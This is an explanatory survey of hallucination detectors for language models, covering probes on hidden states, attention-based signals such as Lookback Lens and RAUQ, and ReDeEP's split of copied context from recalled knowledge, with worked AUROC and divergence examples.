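# Hallucination detectors built on attention patterns and interpretable internal features

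## What the detectors read and what they try to catch

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the material supplied to the model does not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the term in nearly these words and notes that the errors of older, less fluent models were easier to spot. Because fluent errors are hard to notice, researchers build detectors, which are programs that score each answer for how likely it is to be a hallucination. Many detectors use only the model's text, while others measure what happens inside the model as it writes. Some of those measurements are based on a theory of how the model goes wrong, for instance that it draws on its own earlier words instead of the document it has to summarize. Others are raw internal numbers, which a classifier searches for any pattern that goes with errors.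 The main open question about such detectors is whether the theory-based measurements have any advantage over the raw numbers.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then revise these vectors one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta that researchers often use for this work, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

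A layer revises a hidden state by adding to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the update for token i at layer l is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where h is the hidden state, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its feed-forward network.

Attention heads move information between tokens. At the current token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token so far. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head then averages the tokens' value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the current hidden state. An attention weight therefore shows how heavily a head draws on a token, but not what information it moves.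 A head can put a large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero and barely change the hidden state.

The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the network's neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state.

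After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax turn the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A short answer shows where each signal comes from. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when its passage dates Google's founding to 2001. Suppose the model has written "The year is" and the year comes next, as a single token for simplicity. An attention-based detector records the weights that each of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads assigns, at the token "is", to every word of the passage, including "2001", and to every word the model has written. The neuron activations at "is" come from the feed-forward network in each layer. The hidden state is available after every layer, and a researcher can pass it through a sparse autoencoder,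 a separate network that rewrites it as a few active features, many of which people can name. The token probabilities come last, and might be 0.6 for 1998 and 0.3 for 2001.

The model then writes "1998" and computes new hidden states for that token. A detector that reads those states evaluates a claim the model has already written, while one that reads the states at "is" could in principle warn of the error before it appears.

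### Two kinds of hallucination

The Google answer is a contextual hallucination because the text supplied to the model does not support it. The answer is true, since Google's founders started the company in 1998, but it is wrong as a reply to someone who asked what the passage says. A factual hallucination is a false statement that the model makes from its own stored knowledge, with no source supplied. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia.

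Papers label these two kinds of hallucination inconsistently. Hajji and colleagues call the contextual kind intrinsic and the factual kind extrinsic. Alansari and Luqman follow an older usage in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain, so both can be contextual. Bang and colleagues, who built the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025), separate hallucination from factuality and judge extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. By their definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The distinction matters for detectors that use the model's internals, because an error the model learned as fact may look the same internally as a fact.

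The two kinds may need different signals because they involve different failures. In the Google case, the passage contained the correct answer but the model failed to use it, so a detector could naturally look at the attention the model's heads gave to the passage. In the Jeddah case, there is no passage, and the model fails somewhere in recalling a stored fact. A natural sign of this failure is uncertainty, since a model that lacks the fact may guess, and guess differently when asked again.

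### Detection as a scoring problem

Researchers need labeled answers to test a detector. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini to compare each answer with reference answers and label it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. It excludes the abstentions. Each detector then scores the test answers without access to their labels, and a higher score means a greater risk of hallucination.

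A user who wants a yes or no must then choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations, which raises the true positive rate, but also flags more correct answers, which raises the false positive rate. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, measures a detector across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

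For a small case one can work it out by hand. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The answer at 0.9 outscores all three correct answers. The answer at 0.4 outscores two of them and loses to the one at 0.6. That makes five wins out of six, an AUROC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

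Kallner's guide for medical laboratories, *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (2017), describes an equivalent method that uses ranks. When all the answers are ranked from lowest score to highest, the hallucinated ones are third and fifth, so their ranks sum to 8. Subtracting the smallest possible sum for two answers, 1 + 2 = 3, leaves 5, and dividing that by the 6 pairs gives 5/6.

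With a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches one of the two hallucinations and wrongly flags one of the three correct answers. At 0.35, it catches both hallucinations, with the same false alarm. The AUROC is 0.83 whichever threshold is used, so it can't be used to choose one. It also doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. Kallner gives the example of a medical test that catches 90% of sick people and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. If 2% of the people tested are sick, only about 8% of the positive results are right. If a detector had the same rates and the model hallucinated in 2% of its answers, about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong.

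Hajji and colleagues used AUROC to test whether the two kinds of hallucination need different signals. On questions of recalled fact, semantic entropy was the best detector across six open models. It samples several answers (ten in this study), groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It did poorly on questions about a supplied text. When a passage contradicts itself, for example, the model tends to give the same unsupported answer every time, so there is no spread to measure. On such passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, slightly worse than guessing, while a score that combines token probabilities with attention to the input reached 0.72.

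Most of the gain comes from something other than attention to the source. The same score reached 0.71 when it used only each token's attention to the token just before it, which for most of an answer is not part of the source. The researchers also tuned one setting of the attention scores on the same benchmarks they reported. Their result shows that sampling fails on this kind of error and that attention carries some signal, but it does not show that the signal is neglect of the passage.

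### What a detector has access to

Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only text. They might ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and compare them. Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities. The simplest such measure is perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words low probability. White-box detectors use hidden states, attention weights or other internals, so only the company that runs a commercial model can use them on it in most cases.

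On average, more access to the model hardly improves detection. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average AUROC was 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for gray-box and 0.659 for white-box. Scores within the white-box group differed far more than these averages, ranging from about 0.57 to 0.75, with classifiers trained on hidden states among the strongest. Access to the internals therefore makes higher scores possible, but much depends on how the detector uses them.

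### Plain probes and mechanistic signals

The simplest thing to do with a hidden state is to train a classifier on it. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method began as a way to find out whether a network's internal vectors encode grammar, such as parts of speech. A probe for hallucinations can be as small as a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

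$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A plain probe is one trained on raw hidden states with no hypothesis about the mechanism behind the error. (It needs white-box access, even though people sometimes call the approach black-box probing.)

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes SAPLMA, an early detector built to identify false statements without consulting any source. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They made most of the true ones by filling a template from a table, and most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen's atomic number as 34 instead of 1. A language model read each sentence, and they recorded its hidden state at the last token. They trained a small neural network to predict true or false from the hidden states for five topics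 and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not learn facts about the test topic during training. With hidden states from the best of five layers, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sentence probability was a much less reliable guide to truth than the probe. Misspelling Kevin Durant's name in a true sentence cut the sentence's probability under OPT-6.7B by a factor of more than 100 billion, but the probe still classified it as true.

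The probe did worse on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written, which is the case that matters for hallucination. Accuracy with the best layer was 64%, because the probe labeled too many statements as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to pick a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest was 71%. That layer's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.76.

A mechanistic signal is a measurement chosen because of a hypothesis about how the model produces its answer. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that contextual hallucinations depend on how much a model attends to the supplied text compared with its own recent words. They computed that balance for every attention head and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 resulting numbers. For comparison, they trained classifiers in the same way on hidden states. A mechanistic detector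 thus differs from a plain probe in its inputs, though both can use the same classifier.

Their experiment also suggests how to define "better" and "more transferable" when comparing a mechanistic detector with a plain probe. The detector is better if it has the higher AUROC on fresh answers from the same task and model, when both methods have the same labelled answers available for training. It is more transferable if it has the higher AUROC on tasks, datasets or models that neither has trained on. Transferability is judged by that AUROC rather than by how far it falls from the original one, because a detector that starts at 0.55 is already near chance and has little room to fall.

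Chuang and colleagues trained an attention-based detector and a probe on layer 28, using spans of text already marked as hallucinated or not. Which one scored higher depended on the training and test tasks. When trained on question answering, they scored almost the same on new questions (0.912 for the attention-based detector and 0.914 for the probe), and the attention-based detector scored slightly higher on summaries (0.853 to 0.836). When trained on summaries, the attention-based detector scored well above the probe on new summaries (0.888 to 0.833) and slightly below it on questions (0.820 to 0.847).

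### Why a mechanism might help, and why it might not

Mechanistic signals are appealing because they should track the process that fails. If a model invents details because its heads have stopped attending to the source, then attention to the source should fall whether the task is a summary or a question, and whatever the topic. A plain probe will use anything in the hidden states that correlated with errors in its training set, which may be the subject or style of the answer. Chuang and colleagues' probes ranked their training answers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but did clearly worse on new ones, which suggests that some of the correlations they had learned were accidental.

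Attention heads and neurons all add their outputs to the hidden state. If a failure shifts that vector along some direction, a linear probe trained on enough labelled examples can detect it, even if nobody knows the cause. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers differ mostly by a shift along a single direction, and that removing this direction reduced detection to chance. Their examples came in matched pairs, which makes such a shift easier to isolate than it would be in ordinary use.

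The objection is strongest for sparse autoencoders. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that an autoencoder only rewrites the hidden state in other terms, so its features cannot contain information that the hidden state lacks. The objection is weaker for attention weights, because adding up the outputs of all the heads discards information about which head contributed what, and this cannot be recovered from the sum. In principle, then, a detector that reads the separate heads and neurons has more information than one that reads only the hidden state.

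The extra information seems to help very little, at least for recalled facts. Liang and colleagues trained one probe on features up to the hidden state and another on those features plus the separate outputs of heads and feed-forward networks. Across three models and three question sets, the second probe's largest gain in AUROC was 0.009, and it did slightly worse on one combination. Both probes also had features from twenty sampled answers, which already predicted errors well and left little room for improvement. The questions came without source documents, so the experiment did not test the case where attention is most obviously relevant.

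If a mechanistic signal beats a plain probe, it will probably be because the signal carries less information unrelated to the error. The 4,096 numbers in a hidden state also describe the topic, the phrasing and much else, and a probe trained on a few thousand labels can come to rely on any of it. A thousand attention ratios hold less of this information. Leaving it out may reduce accuracy or make no difference on the task that supplied the labels, so a benefit is more likely to appear on a task the labels did not cover.

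## Measuring attention to the supplied text

While a model summarizes an article, each attention head divides its attention between the article and the summary written so far. Lookback Lens, a detector by Chuang and colleagues, turns this division into one number per head.

### The lookback ratio

Suppose the model has read N context tokens and written m tokens of its answer. For a single head, Lookback Lens averages the attention weights α over the context tokens and, separately, over the generated ones:

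$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+m}\alpha_j$$

The lookback ratio compares the two averages:

$$LR = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the average context token gets far more attention than the average generated token, and a ratio near 0 means the opposite. Later papers do not all follow this convention. *LEMON* (2026) does, but in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) a higher ratio means more attention to the answer.

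Each generation step yields a vector of 1,024 ratios, one for each attention head in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The detector averages these vectors over the span it is judging and passes the result to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the source supports the span. The classifier consists of one learned weight per head plus a constant, and its inputs don't include the words of the answer or the hidden states.

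### How length affects the ratio

The ratio changes with the number of tokens the model has written, even if a head divides its attention between the context and those tokens in the same way. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a context of four tokens, an average of 0.15 each. If the model has written two tokens, they share the other 40% and average 0.20, so the ratio is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. If the model has written 20 tokens, they average 0.02, so the ratio is 0.15 / 0.17, or about 0.88.

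In general, a head that gives a share s of its attention to the context has the ratio

$$LR = \frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)\,N}$$

which rises with the length of the answer and falls with the length of the context. With 400 context tokens instead of four, the same 60% share and 20 generated tokens give a ratio of only 0.07. Averaging per token does correct for length if a head spreads its attention evenly over everything, because the ratio then stays at 0.5. It doesn't if the head keeps a fixed share for the context. Answer length and position can therefore pass for grounding in the source.

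Hallucinations are spread unevenly through an answer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, split long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part, using a model that predicts whether one text follows from another (an entailment model). For Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's summaries fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave all three sentences similar attention, and its summaries showed no consistent decline in score.

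Two models are too few to show that the shift in attention causes the errors. But on a model like Llama-3.1, a detector given only how much of the answer had been generated would do better than guessing. Lookback Lens can use this cue because its classifier can give any head a positive or negative weight. Training the same classifier on position and length alone would show how much of its score comes from this cue.

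### The original tests

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and marked the unsupported phrases in the rest. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on 68 of 70 sampled summaries and 47 of 50 sampled answers.

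The researchers avoided the existing HaluEval dataset because GPT-3.5 had written its hallucinated examples on request, while people had supplied the correct ones. A classifier could score well on such data by distinguishing GPT-3.5's writing from human writing.

Lookback Lens and the layer-28 probe had close transfer results, each slightly ahead in one direction, on spans that had already been separated using GPT-4o's marks. Using these spans may inflate both detectors' scores. The hallucinated spans were short phrases, while the supported ones included whole answers and all the text before or after the errors, so an average over a span could reveal its length and therefore its likely label.

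A detector that runs during generation has no marked phrases to work from, so for a more realistic test the researchers slid an eight-token window along each answer and labelled a window as hallucinated if it contained any part of a marked phrase. When the detectors were trained and tested on the same task, the probe was clearly better, with AUROCs of 0.973 on questions and 0.952 on summaries, against 0.871 and 0.853 for Lookback Lens. When they were tested on the other task, Lookback Lens did better, scoring 0.66 in both directions against the probe's 0.577 on summaries and 0.588 on questions.

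This pattern is consistent with attention ratios carrying less incidental information than hidden states. But part of the probe's lead on the original task may be an artefact. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can do well by recognizing the answer. The score of 0.66 is also modest, closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

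The learned weights only partly fit the hypothesis that hallucination goes with low attention to the source. Many heads have weights of the opposite sign, so more attention to the model's own words counts as evidence that the text is supported. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, with given spans, a detector using only the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign scored 0.828, against 0.853 with all the heads. The 100 most positive heads alone scored 0.754, and the 100 most negative alone 0.744. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that some heads ground the answer in the source while others keep it consistent with itself. But individual weights are hard to interpret in a regression on correlated inputs, since a head can get a negative weight just because it corrects for another.

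They also applied the detector from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to the 13B model, which has 1,600 heads. Since the heads in the two models don't correspond one to one, they ran both models over the same text and fitted a linear regression to predict the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. They then used the predicted ratios as input to the existing classifier. On given spans from Natural Questions, a detector trained on the 7B model's answers to other questions scored 0.806 on the 13B model, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the 13B model itself. When the task also changed, the transferred detector scored 0.735 on summaries and 0.782 on questions. Some of the signal therefore carries over between models in the same family. They didn't map a hidden-state probe in the same way, so the experiment can't show that attention transfers any better.

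### Choosing among continuations

Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve answers. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, keeps the one the detector scores as best supported, and repeats the process. The detector cannot choose between single tokens, because the model computes its attention before picking the next token, so every candidate shares the same attention weights.

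Choosing among samples with a Lookback Lens classifier trained only on CNN/DM raised the share of correct summaries on XSum, a different news dataset, from 49.0% to 58.6%. Using the layer-28 probe to choose gave only 48.9%, so sampling alone does not explain the gain. An entailment model that reads only the text did as well as Lookback Lens (59.0%), but it was trained on about 731,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for Lookback Lens. On Natural Questions, Lookback Lens had almost no advantage over the probes. It raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%, while probes on three different layers reached between 73.0% and 73.9%.

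The method fails when none of the eight candidates is right, and generating them takes time. *COMPASS* (2025) instead describes a feedback controller that adjusts the attention heads as the model writes, based on how much the model relies on the context.

### Retests and other attention features

*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) retrained Lookback Lens using Lookback Lens's published code but a different prompt. It also proposed features that use only attention to the passage, not to the instructions or the question. The simplest adds up a head's attention weights over the passage. The others measure how widely the head spreads its attention there (entropy), how similar its pattern is to those of the other heads in its layer, and how far that pattern is from the layer's average.

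A plain sum of attention to the passage has the opposite length problem to the lookback ratio, because it tends to shrink as the model writes more. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a four-token passage gets 67% of the total when the model has written two tokens and 17% when it has written 20. Matys and colleagues therefore also give the classifier the passage's share of all the tokens so far.

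The table compares AUROCs on eight-token windows for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

| Detector and study | Trained on questions, tested on CNN/DM summaries | Trained on CNN/DM summaries, tested on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, Chuang and colleagues | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Layer-28 probe, Chuang and colleagues | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Lookback Lens, Matys and colleagues | 0.681 | 0.521 |
| Layer-28 probe, Matys and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.611 |
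| Attention sum, Matys and colleagues | 0.710 | 0.660 |

Lookback Lens kept its advantage when it was trained on questions and tested on summaries. In the reverse direction, it lost that advantage and scored close to chance. The original classifiers released by Chuang and colleagues did no better in that direction (0.506). Because its transfer depends this much on the prompt, the detector has probably learned something besides whether a model neglects the source.

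The attention sum beat both rivals in the table, but Matys and colleagues reported its scores under whichever head-selection rule did best on the test sets. The choice of rule made little difference to the two results above. On XSum, however, it raised the sum's score from 0.582 to 0.670, which moved it from below to above retrained Lookback Lens at 0.643. Results on newer models were mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and detectors trained on summaries, for instance, the best attention feature scored 0.853 on Natural Questions against 0.768 for a probe on layer 24, but the probe led by 0.860 to 0.766 on HotpotQA, a second question set.

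Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, used a variant of the ratio and measured accuracy instead of AUROC. Their attention classifier, trained on CNN/DM, scored 0.83 on that dataset and 0.66 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.74 and 0.55 for a classifier that used the last layer's hidden states. The 0.66 is modest, because 61% of the model's answers to those questions were correct, so a classifier that approved every answer would have scored 0.61 on the full set. Both classifiers scored near 0.5 on HaluEval.

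A single ratio per head also discards most of the attention pattern. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a network trained on the full pattern, with tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention weights as the links. The network beat Lookback Lens and probes on internal activations at identifying hallucinated tokens in summaries and answers.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, also mark individual tokens, but they use only attention within the answer and ignore attention to the source. For each token and head, they compute three numbers:

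- the average attention that the token gets from later tokens, adjusted for its position
- how evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention over earlier ones

A small transformer takes these numbers for the whole answer as input. Its last layer, a conditional random field, labels neighbouring tokens jointly so that the marked tokens form coherent phrases. The attention comes from running Llama-3-8B-Instruct over text that other models wrote, so the method also works on the output of closed models such as GPT-4.

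They tested it on RAGTruth, a set of answers with hallucinated phrases marked, and measured F1. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a detector finds most of the hallucinated tokens and raises few false alarms. Their detector scored 55.3 on descriptions of businesses written from structured data, 42.7 on summaries and 56.3 on questions. A fine-tuned Llama-3 scored lower on the first two tasks (50.4 and 41.6) but higher on questions (59.7). Lookback Lens scored 20.5 on questions and almost zero on the other tasks, because it labelled nearly every token as supported.

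That failure reflects the threshold as much as the signal, because hallucinated tokens are rare in this dataset and a detector can rank tokens fairly well while scoring all of them below the cut-off. Lookback Lens also used a much simpler classifier and was applied to text from other models, which Chuang and colleagues had warned makes attention less meaningful. Still, a detector using only attention within the answer competed with a fine-tuned model, so detecting contextual hallucinations does not require measuring attention to the context.

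### Attention when no text is supplied

When a model answers a question from memory, there is no supplied document to measure its attention to. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2026) instead measures attention to the token just before the current one. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, Llama-3.1 8B wrote "falcon", but the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply.

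Their detector, RAUQ, needs no labelled examples. In each layer it picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence c for each token i from the probability p that the model gave that token, the head's attention a to the preceding token, and the confidence in that preceding token:

$$c_i = \alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

For the first token, c is the token's probability. The mixing weight α is 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. Suppose the previous confidence was 0.8 and the new token has a probability of 0.5. If the head's attention is 0.7, the new confidence is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.55. If the attention drops to 0.1, the confidence drops to about 0.16. Low confidence carries over to later tokens, which is useful because a model may assign high probability to tokens that follow from its own mistake. RAUQ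 averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and takes the highest result from the middle third of the layers.

This adds 0.3% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers add 400% or more. The gain in detection AUROC over perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, is small. Across four models and three kinds of task, RAUQ averaged 0.716 and perplexity 0.710.

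Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared RAUQ with trained detectors, measuring how much average answer quality improves when a user discards the most suspicious answers. Zero means no better than discarding at random, and one is perfect. Lookback Lens averaged 0.495 over ten datasets when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, compared with 0.432 for RAUQ. When trained on the other nine datasets, Lookback Lens fell to 0.166. In the same test, two detectors based on hidden states scored 0.179 and 0.221, and SAPLMA scored 0.027. Lookback Lens scored zero on CNN/DM summaries, although its training data included two other summarization datasets. Many of the ten datasets have no source document, which puts Lookback Lens at a disadvantage, but that does not explain its score on the summaries.

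Hajji and colleagues adapted RAUQ's way of carrying confidence forward. One version replaces attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input, because they took a lack of attention to it as a sign that the model was relying on its own assumptions instead of the supplied evidence.

### Does attention show what the model used?

The case for Lookback Lens depends on the assumption that a model uses the passages it attends to, which researchers have disputed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of which words mattered to a prediction, and that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports that when parts of a model's internal representations were erased to test their importance, attention weights only roughly predicted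 which parts mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by the term, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, since attention is trained together with the rest of it. They trained models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with different attention patterns. When tested outside these models, the artificial patterns were less useful than the original ones. A learned pattern is therefore not arbitrary just because another pattern could produce the same output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this debate mostly concerned models that classify text, so its results may not carry over to models that write it.

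In current language models, attention weights can differ from how much a token is used, partly because they leave out value vectors. *Contribution Weights* (2026) breaks a token's contribution down into its attention weight, the size of its value vector and how well that vector aligns with the head's output. By this measure, the first token of a text often contributes very little despite getting a large share of attention. It acts as an attention sink, a token that draws attention regardless of its meaning. If the first token counts as context, a head that attends mostly to it will look well grounded. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) points out that a token with little attention can also contribute substantially through its value vector.

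A detector can work without explaining anything, as long as its scores correlate with errors. The objection therefore does not affect the measured AUROCs. It does weaken the reason for expecting a detector to transfer to other datasets, which was that the detector tracks the failure itself rather than an attention pattern that happens to accompany it in one dataset.

One response is to calibrate attention against experiments. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that removes parts of the source, records how the model's output changes, and learns a weighting of the heads that predicts the change. Its predictions were about as good as those of methods that require much more computation. Attention weights therefore contain information about what the model used, provided that someone has first worked out which heads are reliable.

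Another response is to correct the attention weights for the size of the value vectors, which Ogasa and Arase tried with their detector. The correction raised F1 on summaries from 42.7 to 44.5, lowered it on questions from 56.3 to 55.6, and barely changed it on the business descriptions.

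## Separating copied context from recalled knowledge

A head can attend to the right part of a document while the model writes something the document doesn't support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured how often this happens in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. For each hallucinated phrase, they found the part of the source that got the most attention while the model wrote the phrase, and used GPT-4o to judge whether that part exposed the error. It did in 77.5% of cases, so in most of these errors the model attended to the relevant text but did not use it.

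ReDeEP detects hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In its explanation of hallucinations, some attention heads copy information from the documents, while feed-forward networks add knowledge stored in the model's weights. It is based on the hypothesis that hallucinations occur when the copied information has too little influence on the answer and the stored knowledge has too much. ReDeEP scores each influence separately and assumes that the documents are correct and relevant.

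### The external context score

At each generated token n, ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most. With 400 context tokens, that is 40. It averages their hidden states at the model's last layer L to get a vector e, and compares e with the last-layer hidden state of token n:

$$E_n = \frac{e \cdot x_n^{L}}{\|e\|\,\|x_n^{L}\|}$$

The score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The head affects the score only by selecting context tokens. If the head selects the right tokens but later layers lose the information, the score should still be low. The lookback ratio would be high in that case, because it measures only attention.

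ReDeEP uses this score only for copying heads, which make the model more likely to write the tokens they attend to. Researchers can identify these heads from the model's weights. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices by the model's input and output vocabulary matrices gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every token. In a copying head, most eigenvalues of this table are positive. The table is large, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so Sun and colleagues estimate the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the sum of the table's diagonal and bounds on the eigenvalues. Their ranking uses the absolute value of the diagonal sum, so a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it attends to might also rank highly.

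### The parametric knowledge score

The second score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities as if the model ended at that layer. ReDeEP applies the lens just before and just after the network, which gives two distributions p and q, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

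$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they don't overlap.

In the earlier example of a passage that dates Google's founding to 2001, suppose the vocabulary contains only "2001", "1998" and "2004". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before the network and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after it, so the average m is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The first sum is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0, or about 0.090. The second is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0, or about 0.097. The score is half their total, about 0.093. If the network had changed the probabilities only to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, the score would be about 0.0015.

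The divergence is symmetric, so a network that moved the probabilities the other way, from "1998" to the passage's "2001", would also score 0.093. The score therefore measures how much the network changed the prediction, but not whether it moved it away from the source. It also does not show that the change came from stored knowledge, because the network's input already includes whatever the heads have copied. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are approximate proxies.

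### Combining the scores

ReDeEP adds up the knowledge scores P over a set F of feed-forward layers and subtracts the context scores E over a set A of copying heads:

$$H_n = \alpha\sum_{l \in F} P_n^{l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_n^{l,h}$$

An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. F contains the layers whose knowledge scores correlate most strongly with hallucination on labelled answers. The weight α is always 1. Sun and colleagues chose β and the number of heads and layers separately for each model and dataset, using labelled validation data.

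The resulting settings vary widely. On RAGTruth, the token version uses one head and ten feed-forward layers for LLaMA-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 layers for Llama-3-8B. Using 30 layers fits poorly with the idea that a few late layers add too much knowledge. The settings also transferred poorly to another dataset in at least one case. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) ran ReDeEP for Llama-3-8B on Dolly, a smaller set of summaries, answers and extracted facts. ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

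A second version of ReDeEP works on chunks of text instead of tokens. For each chunk of the answer, it finds the document chunk that a head attends to most and compares the two using a separate text-embedding model, which turns each chunk into a vector. It averages the knowledge scores over the tokens in each chunk. This version is faster, but its context score depends partly on the embedding model's measure of similarity.

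### Evidence that these components matter

In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Heads that ranked higher as copying heads tended to have a larger gap (correlation 0.41). Since nearly every head showed a gap, much of it probably reflects a general difference between the two sets of answers rather than something specific to copying. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated answers.

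Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to networks in adjacent layers. Changing the selected components lowered the probability the model gave to truthful answers more than changing the controls did. The model thus depends on these components to write supported text. The experiment doesn't show that their ordinary variation causes hallucinations, since a tenfold increase is far larger than anything in normal use.

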